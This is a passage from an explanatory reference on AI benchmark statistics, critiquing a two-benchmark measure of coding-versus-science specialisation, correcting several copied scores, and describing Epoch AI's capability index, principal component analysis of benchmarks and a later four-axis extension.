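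correlation of (X − Y) with Z = (r_XZ − r_YZ) / √(2 × (1 − r_XY))

where each r is the correlation between the two measures named. Suppose a third benchmark correlates at 0.9 with GPQA Diamond and at 0.6 with SWE-bench Verified. With a correlation of 0.72 between those two, science tilt must correlate at 0.40 with the third benchmark. A result like that would not be evidence that developers had given up coding for science. A tilt contains no information beyond the two scores that went into it, and the same is true of h.

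#### More than one test per skill

A measure built on two benchmarks also doesn't show whether a model is strong at coding or only at one particular coding test. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* uses several benchmarks for each skill. It estimates a model's capability from maths or software engineering benchmarks alone, on a scale comparable to Epoch AI's general index. A model with 160 in maths and 155 overall performs on maths tests like a typical model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a skill and gives a 90% uncertainty interval for each estimate.

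Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that, by this measure, Anthropic's models have been better at software engineering than their general scores suggest in most generations. They have been weaker at maths, though Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. This better evidence supports the direction of Amin's average for Anthropic, but it doesn't confirm the size of any single h, and it compares software engineering with maths rather than science.

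### Effective robustness in image recognition

Image recognition researchers worked through many of these problems several years earlier. They wanted to know which models best handled photographs unlike their training data. Accuracy on the new photographs alone was a poor measure of this, because models that did well on a standard test usually did well on the new photographs too.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined "effective robustness" as a model's accuracy on the new pictures minus the accuracy that a trend across models predicts from its standard score. This is the same kind of quantity as h, but they fitted the trend only to 78 ordinary models and then used it to judge models with special training. Amin fitted the line to the same models being judged, so a cluster of specialists would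 shift it towards themselves.

Taori and colleagues also warned that a model can score above the trend and still perform worse. Models trained to resist deliberately altered images averaged 6.7 points above the trend on one video test. But among models with a common design called ResNet-50, those trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on that test than those that weren't. They were above the trend because their scores on the standard test were so much lower that the trend predicted even worse video scores than they got.

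The trends in this field were also much tighter than Amin's. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that the standard score often accounted for more than 99% of the variation in accuracy on new pictures, after they stretched the scale near 0% and 100%. Amin's trend accounts for 52% of the variation in science scores. With so little scatter in the picture trends, even a small residual was noteworthy. One exception was tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, on which models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

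Later work showed that the choice of reference test could reverse the result. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with models trained on captioned pictures from the YFCC collection. The YFCC models looked more robust when the reference was ImageNet scores, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was scores on a YFCC test. Each group scored lower on the reference test that didn't match its training data, which lowered its predicted score and raised its residual.

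Shi and colleagues responded by predicting from both reference tests at once. In a related comparison on small images, this cut the ImageNet models' average residual on one test from 3.9 points to 0.6.

Amin's h uses a single reference test, so a model can get a high value just by being bad at the kind of coding in SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V2.5 and o1 have the two highest values in the panel, and both had below-average science scores.

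## Checking the two-benchmark findings against the source scores

DeepSeek-V2.5 has the highest h in Amin's panel because of a copying error. Amin lists its GPQA Diamond score as 66.2%, but that is its score on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of academic knowledge. Its GPQA Diamond score is 41.3%, according to DeepSeek's (2024) technical report on V3, which includes both scores. Amin's table has the same error for V3, listing its MMLU-Pro score of 75.9% instead of its GPQA Diamond score of 59.1%.

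A third score is wrong. Amin gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a science score of 74.1%, but the figure in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is 89.9%. It's unclear where 74.1% came from. It could be a result with less computation per question, but then it still wouldn't belong beside the coding score of 79.6%, which Anthropic measured at maximum effort.

The table shows how these three corrections change h, the gap between a model's science score and the score Amin's line predicts from its coding score. The corrected values here and below were recalculated for this reference and are not Amin's figures.

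| Release | Coding | Science in Amin's table | Science in the developer's document | Science the published line predicts | h in Amin's table | Corrected h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6 | 74.1 | 89.9 | 87.2 | −13.1 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.8 | 66.2 | 41.3 | 55.0 | +11.2 | −13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0 | 75.9 | 59.1 | 67.9 | +8.0 | −8.8 |

Independent tests support the corrections. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks itself, has tested 28 of the 34 entries in the panel, and the results are in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*. For 24 of them, Amin's score is within 5 points of the nearest Vals AI result. The other four are more than 10 points off: DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 3. (V2.5 is not among the models Vals AI tested.)

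No corrected version of the paper seems to have appeared, and the second version relies more heavily on the wrong scores than the first. In the May abstract, Amin wrote only that DeepSeek "reversed" and that Anthropic "oscillates". In the revised abstract, Amin uses DeepSeek's reversal as the example of a permanent shift and Anthropic's recoveries as the example of reversible ones.

### What is left of the reversal and the excursions

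With the corrected score, the values of h for Anthropic's eight models, in the order of Amin's table, are −26.2, −12.1, −10.3, −13.0, −2.6, −0.9, +2.7 and +3.5. Sonnet 4.6 no longer departs from the upward trend. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, interrupts the rise, and it is less than 3 points below the model before it. Anthropic's average, which leaves out Claude 3.5 Haiku, moves from −6.9 to −4.7, just inside the range Amin calls balanced.

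Amin describes Opus 4.6 as the release that brought Anthropic back towards reasoning after Sonnet 4.6, but Opus 4.6 came first. In the Sonnet 4.6 system card, published on 17 February, Anthropic already referred to Opus 4.6 as recently released.

Amin's dashboard contains the same kind of mistake for two other developers. It shows a recovery from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.2 Pro, an older model. It also shows Google giving up coding for reasoning between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, though Vals AI dates the Pro model to November 2025 and the Flash model to December. Amin concludes that all three developers show the same pattern of excursion and recovery, but each of the three examples places a newer model before an older one.

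The dashboard also divides the change in science by the change in coding between consecutive releases. From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the ratio is −3.88, which Amin interprets as coding "optimized at reasoning cost". With the correct score, science rose by 6.5 points and coding by 2.4, so the ratio is +2.7.

The source scores don't support DeepSeek's supposed reversal either. Its h goes from −13.7 for V2.5 to −8.8 for V3, +2.2 for R1 and −4.7 for V3.2, whereas Amin reported a steady fall from +11.2 to −4.7. Between V2.5 and V3.2, its science score rose by 38.6 points, about 9 more than the published line predicts from its progress in coding. The largest change in h came between V3 and R1, when coding rose by 2.6 points and science by 12.4. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of steps before it answers, and V3 is not. That difference probably explains the jump better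 than a decision to favour science over coding.

V2.5's coding score is doubtful as well. Amin has 16.8%, but DeepSeek reports 22.6%, which would lower the model's h further, to −16.7.

The difference between developers' slopes also shrinks, from fivefold to about twofold. DeepSeek's slope rises from 0.23 to 0.67, Google's stays at 1.15, and OpenAI's is now the lowest, at 0.55.

### Refitting the trend

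The corrections also change the line itself. Its slope is the sum of the products of the models' differences from the two averages, divided by the sum of the squared differences in coding. Changing only the three science scores raises the sum of products from 4,942.7 to 6,758.6. The coding scores are the same as before, so the other sum stays at 9,633.4:

slope = 6,758.6 / 9,633.4 = 0.702

The line has to pass through the average coding score, 64.95, and the new average science score, 78.94:

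intercept = 78.94 − 0.702 × 64.95 ≈ 33.4

For the correlation we also need the sum of the squared differences in science, which is now 6,600.2:

r = 6,758.6 / √(9,633.4 × 6,600.2) = 0.848

| | Published panel | Three scores corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.513 | 0.702 |
| Intercept | 46.4 | 33.4 |
| Correlation | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Share of variation in science accounted for | 52% | 72% |
| Typical residual | 8.2 points | 7.4 points |

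About two-thirds of the increase in the sum of products comes from V2.5. Its coding score is 48 points below average, so it has far more influence on the slope than a model near the average. If we also change its coding score to 22.6, the slope becomes 0.72 and the correlation 0.84.

Amin gives the published slope a 95% confidence interval of ±0.08, which would rule out 0.70. But 0.08 is roughly one standard error. The 95% interval should be about ±0.18 for the published slope and about ±0.16 for the corrected one.

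The corrected trend is also better at predicting scores for models from a developer left out of the fit. As before, we leave out each of the four largest developers in turn and fit the line to the other developers' models. The average error falls from 9.2 points to 7.0. Guessing the other models' average science score now gives an error of 13.5 points, up from 10.5, so knowing a model's coding score cuts the error roughly in half. The change is largest for DeepSeek, where the line's error is now 5.3 points, compared with 18.1 for the simple guess.

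So the same three errors produced two of Amin's most striking findings about individual developers and hid part of the trend they shared. An error in a science score enters h at full size, and an error in a coding score enters at about half size with the opposite sign. But h varies less than the scores do, because it is the residual left after the line removes the part they share. V2.5's error of 24.9 points is about twice the standard deviation of the science scores but about three times the typical residual. A comparison between two releases can contain errors from both.

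Large residuals also attract attention, and large errors tend to produce them. Amin's rule of following up on any h beyond 10 points would have caught two of the three mistakes if the follow-up had started with the original documents.

#### Errors close to the line

Residuals won't reveal every mistake. Llama 4 Maverick has an unremarkable h of +2.4 in Amin's table, from scores of 70.3% in coding and 84.8% in science. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news article from February 2025, gives those same scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its most computation-heavy setting. Meta's *Llama 4* has no SWE-bench score for Maverick. It lists a 69.8 under reasoning and knowledge, in a row labeled DocVQA. DocVQA tests document reading and already appears higher up with a different score, so the label is probably a mistake for GPQA Diamond. Vals AI measured 69.4% on GPQA Diamond, which is consistent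 with that.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore probably appears in the panel twice, once under its own name with its standard scores and once as Meta's Maverick. Removing the Maverick row leaves the corrected slope at 0.70 and the correlation at 0.85. The mistake went unnoticed because a real pair of scores from another model usually falls near the trend.

One of Amin's five successful predictions for April may have a similar problem. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, has the same two scores in the table as its predecessor GLM-5, 77.8% and 86.0%. Vals AI got different science scores for them, 83.3% for GLM-5 and 84.5% for GLM-5.1. If Amin copied the older model's row, the GLM-5.1 entry wasn't a test of the trend.

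In other rows, both scores for Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro match those in Anthropic's system card. The card also has the 80.0% and 93.2% that Amin lists for GPT-5.2 Pro, but in a column for "all models" of GPT-5.2. The two scores may therefore come from different versions of GPT-5.2, in which case the row's h of +5.9 does not describe any single model.

### The same model at different settings

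Even two correctly copied scores may not be comparable, because the model may have been run with different settings. The most important setting is how much a model thinks before it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the first models with a switch for this. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains that turning on extended thinking makes the same model spend more effort on a question, and that developers can limit how much. The gain varies by skill. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes "a notable boost in math and science".

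Vals AI's results show how much this can matter on GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 85.4 | 62.1 | +23.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.3 | 67.4 | +7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.9 | 79.6 | +6.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.3 | 76.3 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 76.5 | 81.6 | −5.1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's label depends on whether thinking is on. Given Amin's coding score of 62.3%, h is −10.9 with thinking off, which is far enough from the line to trigger a follow-up, and −3.1 with thinking on, which counts as balanced. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with thinking on, so no fixed correction would make the two settings comparable.

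Some developers go further and base a score on many attempts at each question. Grok 3's 84.6% in Amin's table is a majority vote over 64 attempts, according to *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*. Replacing it with the 74.2% that Vals AI measured would change the model's h from +8.7 to −1.7. For its highest Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores on GPQA Diamond, Anthropic generated 256 answers to each question and had a separate scoring model choose the best, according to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. These results are real, but they aren't comparable to another model's score from a single attempt at each question.

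Coding scores depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model read files, edit them and run tests. DeepSeek used a scaffold called Agentless for every model in its V3 report and limited each answer to about 8,000 tokens (word fragments). Anthropic reports 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, but the model got 76.8% when the team behind SWE-bench ran it with the same simple agent as its competitors. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed that run because the results did not come from the models' developers. Using the 76.8% score would raise the model's h by about 2 points, from −0.9 to +1.2. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also uses the same setup for all models on a harder coding benchmark, as described in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

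Developers also haven't always run the same tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. GPT-5 scored 74.9%. Its score on the full set would have been about 71.5% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks and about 76% if it had solved them all. Even the worst case would move h by less than 2 points, so the missing tasks matter much less than thinking effort.

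The same model name can also refer to different versions. DeepSeek tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got 50.8% in coding and 65.0% in science. Amin has 49.0% and 59.4%. Amin's 59.4% may be from the June version, but Vals AI got 59.3% in science for what it calls the latest version, so the difference could also come from how the questions were asked. With a science score of 65.0%, the model's h would be −6.5 instead of −12.1.

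### Three dated predictions

Amin also made seven predictions with pass and fail criteria, for releases after May 2026. Three of them concern DeepSeek, Google and the correlation itself. (The predictions about saturation come up later.)

Amin predicted that h would be below zero for DeepSeek's next two releases. An h above +5 for either would count as a failure. DeepSeek released an updated V4 Pro on 13 August, and Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026) gives it 96.4% in coding and 92.4% in science. Its h is −3.4, which fits the prediction. But the published line predicts 95.9% in science at that coding score, which is more than any model has scored in Vals AI's tests, so almost any model that good at SWE-bench Verified would have had a negative h.

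The other release, V4 Flash 0731, scored 89.9% in science. It meets the criterion only if its coding score is above 84.8%, so the science score alone is not enough to test the prediction.

V4 Pro came second of 82 models on SWE-bench Verified when Vals AI first tested it, but 33rd of 52 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another coding benchmark. Its negative h therefore does not mean that it is a coding specialist.

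For Google, Amin predicted an h above +3 for both of the next two releases. The prediction fails if either is below zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the models that followed, scored 93.4% in Vals AI's science test. It would pass with a coding score below about 86% and fail with one above about 92%. Without a comparable coding score, this prediction is also open. A model with 90% in coding needs almost 95.6% in science to pass, again more than Vals AI has recorded for any model. The prediction could therefore fail because Google caught up in coding, even if its science scores remained among the best.

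The last of the three predictions is that the correlation between coding and science will be above 0.5 on any panel of more than 30 leading models by May 2027. A correlation below 0.3 would count as a failure. The prediction is on course, since adding the five April models to the corrected panel gives a correlation of 0.86 across 39 models, compared with the 0.75 Amin reports. However, most of the 39 models were already in the panel when Amin made the prediction, so this is weak evidence that it will hold for new ones.

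The result will also depend on which models count as leading. Among the 18 models in the corrected panel that score above 72% in coding, the correlation is 0.64. Without Claude Haiku 4.5, it drops to 0.49, just under Amin's threshold. A panel of only the newest and strongest models could fall below the threshold because their coding scores are so close together, even if the relation between the two skills hasn't changed.

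## One general scale and what it leaves over

Three wrong scores could overturn some of Amin's conclusions because each model in the panel had only two scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses many more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind the ECI and fits it to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI has since added more benchmarks. Its *Overview* gives a count of 41, and the newer list in *Included benchmarks* has 59 and covers 264 models.

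Most models have taken only a few of the tests. The 1,324 scores fill about a fifth of a table with 179 rows and 38 columns, so a plain average would compare models on different tests, some much harder than others. The ECI avoids this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together. Two models with no test in common can still be compared through a third model that shares tests with each.

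### From capability to score

Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

This is a logistic curve, a stretched S that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

The slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ECI of 150, the prediction on ARC-AGI is

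0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966

1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)) = 0.72, or 72%.

On WeirdML the same model should score 59%.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the usual reason for such differences. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard separates models sharply, but only near that level of difficulty, while a benchmark with more varied questions covers a wider range of models less precisely.

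The curves provide an expected score for each benchmark, which raw scores alone do not. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini an ECI of 142 at its medium setting. The model scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a school maths competition, and 19% on FrontierMath, which goes up to research-level problems. Most of the 59-point gap between these two maths tests comes from FrontierMath being much harder.

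#### Why the scale needs two anchors

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference C − D enters the formula. Doubling all of these values and halving the slopes changes no prediction either. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. On the public scale, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

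Saying that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet would therefore be meaningless, but differences on the scale can be compared. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

#### What happens to the scores first

Epoch AI adjusts the scores before fitting the curves. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the guessing score of 25% becomes 0%, so a raw score of 85% counts as 80%. On a test with known faulty questions, the highest score a model could legitimately get counts as 100%. If a model has results at several settings, Epoch AI uses only the best one on each benchmark.

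This last rule reduces the problem of comparing one model with thinking on to another with thinking off. But a model's best coding score may come from one setting and its best science score from another. The ECI then describes the upper end of what the model can do, which the model may not reach in any single setting.

The original fit minimized the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. The current version is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI publishes the average of each model's range and a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval, because their values are fixed by definition.

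### How well one number predicts

Ho and colleagues tested the curves on scores they had left out of the fit, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did equally well, so the exact shape of the curve matters little.

This is a good result for a method that gives each model a single number. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But 10 points is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard, so models can still have considerable individual strengths and weaknesses that the single number doesn't capture.

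The scale also predicted a result from outside the pool. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Most of the tasks involve software. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models. On the rest, it accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for a line that used only GPQA Diamond. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, did worse on its own than guessing the average. Few models had both a SWE-bench Verified score and a time horizon, so this isn't strong evidence against the test, but it suggests that a broad index can be a better guide to software work than a single coding benchmark. METR's time horizons have since joined the ECI's pool, so they can no longer serve as an outside check.

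### How closely the benchmarks agree

One number can predict so many scores only if the benchmarks rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI measured this by calculating Spearman's rank correlation for every pair in a set of 17 benchmarks, with at least five models in common per pair. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

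The three figures may not all belong to the 17-benchmark version. An earlier version, Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, has the same 0.79 and 0.68 for 15 benchmarks. The notes under the current chart still describe 15 benchmarks, with an average of 0.73, but swap the two category figures. The swapped figures would mean that coding tests correlate better with maths tests than with other coding tests. The swap is almost certainly a mistake, since the earlier version and the summary above the notes both give the higher figure for benchmarks in the same category.

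The gap of 0.11 between the two medians is small. A maths benchmark would show most of what a coding benchmark shows about a model's rank.

But five models in common is very few. If two benchmarks ranked five models at random, the correlation would be 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. If the two rankings were identical, swapping two neighbouring models in one of them would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The median over many pairs of benchmarks is steadier than the correlation for any single pair, but the pairs aren't independent because they share models and benchmarks. Some of the agreement also comes from comparing old models with new ones, which differ on almost any test.

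The ECI's correlations with the benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. High correlations are partly expected, because the ECI is calculated from those same benchmarks.

### What remains after the general component

In late 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for patterns that a single scale misses. The tool was principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models. With only two benchmarks, the result is familiar. If c and s are a model's standardised scores in coding and science, and the two are positively correlated, the components are

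first component = (c + s) / √2

second component = (c − s) / √2

The first component is overall performance and the second is tilt. With a correlation of r, the first accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the variation. In Amin's corrected panel, r is 0.85, so overall performance accounts for about 92% of the variation and tilt for about 8%.

The second component must be at right angles to the first. This means that if we multiply the two components' weights for each benchmark and add up the products, the total is zero. Here it is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, ignoring the √2. Without this condition, the best choice for the second component would be a copy of the first, which would count the same variation again. Each later component must be at right angles to all the earlier ones.

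The products of the two components' weights on each benchmark must add up to zero, so if the first component has only positive weights, the second must have both positive and negative ones. The second component will therefore always look like a trade-off between two groups of benchmarks, even if no developer gave up one skill for another.

#### Burnham's two components

Burnham used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. Principal component analysis needs a complete table, so Burnham filled each gap with an average of the five most similar models' scores, weighted towards the closest models. Before averaging, Burnham stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, where a difference of one point means more.

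The first component accounted for about half the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. GPQA Diamond had a weight of 0.30, SWE-bench Verified 0.23 and FrontierMath's hardest tier 0.19. This component measures the same general capability as the ECI.

Half of the variance is less than Epoch AI's correlations would suggest. If every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73, the first component would account for roughly three-quarters. However, the correlation study used ranks and included only benchmarks with enough models in common, while many scores in Burnham's table were estimates.

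Seven benchmarks make up most of the second component:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer through its screen | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer through its screen | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |
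| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solving research-level maths problems | −0.26 |

The component has positive weights on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, and negative weights on vision and maths. When Burnham showed the list to a colleague, they recognised Claude, and Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini.

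Ho and colleagues summarise the component as strong coding with weak vision and maths. But the seven benchmarks that account for about 80% of it don't include SWE-bench Verified, so the component seems to have more to do with operating software than with repairing it. Because of the right-angle condition, the minus sign on FrontierMath doesn't show that Anthropic sacrificed maths. A new Claude model could improve at maths and still move further towards the Claude end by improving even more at office work.

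#### Is the second component real?

Principal component analysis always produces a second component, even from random numbers, so Burnham needed a way to tell whether this one was larger than chance would produce. Parallel analysis does this by repeating the calculation on data that contain no pattern. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* sets out the steps:

1. Generate many tables of random numbers, for example 100, with as many rows and columns as the real one.
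2. Calculate the size of every component in each random table.
3. Compare the first real component with the first random ones, the second with the second ones, and so on. The cut-off is either the average of the random sizes or the value that 95% of them fall below.
4. Keep the real components until one fails to exceed its cut-off.

A component's size, or eigenvalue, is the amount of variation it accounts for, on a scale where each standardised benchmark contributes 1. An older rule keeps every component larger than 1, because such a component accounts for more variation than a single benchmark. This rule keeps too many components. With ten unrelated benchmarks and thirty models, the first component would typically have a size of about 2 by chance, because the method picks the direction in which scores happen to vary most.

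In Burnham's analysis, the first component was far larger than its counterpart in random data. The second was borderline, and the others were no larger than noise.

Burnham's method of filling in missing scores may have made the second component look stronger than it is. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, so a few real results on The Agent Company may have shaped the filled-in scores for the rest of the family. The random tables would provide a fair comparison only if they had the same gaps, filled in the same way, but Burnham mentions only that they had the same shape. Still, chance is unlikely to put five models from one developer at one end and five from another at the other, so the pattern is probably real, although its size is uncertain. Burnham sees it as slight evidence that general capability is "contingent", built up skill by skill, rather than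 "deep".

### How a specialist looks on one scale

Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. How low its ECI is depends on what that field is. Suppose two models, V and W, have scores only on WeirdML and ARC-AGI. V's WeirdML score is what the curves predict for an ECI of 150, and its ARC-AGI score is what they predict for 140. W's scores match 140 on WeirdML and 150 on ARC-AGI. The table shows the single ECI that minimises the squared errors for each model.

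| Model | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Best-fitting ECI | Residual on WeirdML | Residual on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 59% | 25% | 142 | +16 | −7 |
| W | 39% | 72% | 148 | −17 | +7 |

Each model is 10 ECI points better at one test than at the other, but W ends up 6 points ahead. ARC-AGI has more influence because its slope is steeper. Moving the estimate by one ECI point changes the predicted ARC-AGI score much more than the predicted WeirdML score, so the fit stays closer to the ARC-AGI result. In practice, a model needs at least four scores to get an ECI, and the Bayesian version also accounts for some benchmarks being noisier than others. But a specialist's ECI can still be well above or below the middle of its skills, and its specialisation shows up only in the residuals.

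Ho and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicts, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photo was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic favours coding and Google favours tasks that involve images.

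Amin's panel gives the opposite impression of Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose h of −12.1 there makes it look like a coding specialist. Amin compared coding with science alone, so the comparisons differ. The coding scores may differ too, because Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified itself.

#### The make-up of the pool

A specialist model also scores higher on the general scale if the pool contains many tests of its speciality. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. They think their pool leans towards maths and reasoning.

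Cybersecurity is at the other extreme. The general pool has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so exceptional skill at finding security flaws hardly raises a model's general score. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a cybersecurity index but no general ECI.

### Separate indices for separate skills

That cybersecurity index is one of three that Epoch AI now publishes alongside its general index. The other two cover maths and software engineering, and they supported the direction of Amin's average for Anthropic. For those two, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates only the models' capabilities. The cybersecurity index needed a new joint fit with 34 extra benchmarks.

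According to Epoch AI, only benchmarks on which the model scores between 5% and 95% now count toward the minimum of two per field. Scores outside that range are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

The difference between a model's maths index and its general ECI measures specialisation better than h does, but the anchors limit it in two ways.

Epoch AI scales the indices so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150 in every field. All the indices therefore rise at about the same overall pace, even if every developer makes faster progress in software engineering than in maths. They can show only that one model or family has pulled ahead of the others in a field, or that there has been a sudden jump.

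The second limit is that neither anchor can appear specialised, because each has the same value on every index by definition. Yet in Burnham's analysis, one anchor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was among the five most Claude-like models, and the other, GPT-5, was among the five least. The indices treat these two very different models as equally balanced and measure other models' strengths against them. Epoch AI's finding that Claude models are relatively strong in software engineering therefore describes how later models compare with this pair. A different pair could change the size of the gap, and might reverse a gap of a point or two.

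### Four axes instead of one

A single scale works even worse when it includes people as well as models. On ARC-AGI, graduates in science and engineering score 98%. On GPQA Diamond, highly skilled people from other fields score 22%, slightly below chance. Many models show the opposite pattern, scoring higher on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI, so no single ranking of test-takers can be right for both benchmarks.

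To deal with this, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the index to four abilities in August 2026. They fitted models and nine groups of people together, from average adults to committees of experts, and treated each thinking setting of a model as a separate test-taker. Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has four positive weights for how much it depends on each one. A weighted sum of the abilities replaces the single C in the curve, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Unlike in Burnham's second component, being good at one thing never counts against a model.

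The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each:

- Fluid intelligence covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and the physics pictures in VPCT.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning covers chemistry and biology questions, parts of GPQA, and FrontierMath.
- Agentic capabilities covers long tasks, such as the software repairs in SWE-Bench Pro and the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.
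- Legacy question answering covers older tests that most models had nearly mastered by 2024.

Coding and science, the two skills in Amin's panel, fall mainly on different axes.

The data alone did not determine these axes. Only 6% of the table had scores, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore added a strict ordering of the human groups, with experts at least as good as generalists at everything, and a mild expectation that each release improves on its predecessor in the same family. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same axes, although four runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently.

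Four axes predicted scores better than one. The researchers estimated how well each version would predict any single score from all the others. They measured this by summing the logarithms of the probabilities each version assigned to the actual scores, so a higher sum means better prediction.

| Version | Difference from the final version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | −1,000 | 33 |
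| Three axes, both assumptions | −191 | 14 |
| Four axes, neither assumption | −107 | 18 |
| Four axes, both assumptions (final) | 0 | – |

Most of the improvement over one axis came from the extra axes, since four axes without the assumptions already predicted scores far better than one axis. But part of the improvement may come from separating people from models, which matters less to someone comparing two models. The test was also easier than predicting a new release, because it left out one score at a time and often kept the same model's score at another thinking setting in the data.

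The assumption about families also makes new releases harder to judge, because when a new model has few scores on an axis, the fit fills in the expected improvement. This is clearest on the legacy axis. No leading model has been run on the tests that define it most purely, so recent models' positions there come from the assumption, and the researchers left the axis out of their forecasts.

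## How many separate capabilities the data can support

Epoch AI gives each model one general score, while the researchers who extended its index gave each model four. Studies using a related method, factor analysis, have found between one and eight underlying abilities. The number of abilities affects what we can infer from a new model's high score on one test. If coding is a separate ability, a model that scores unusually high on one coding test will probably do so on the next, but if benchmarks have only one ability in common, it may not.

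### Shared variation and loadings

Factor analysis assumes that a few hidden abilities, called factors, affect scores on many benchmarks at once. Everything else that affects a benchmark is specific to it. With a single factor, the equation for each benchmark is

standardised score = loading × factor + specific part

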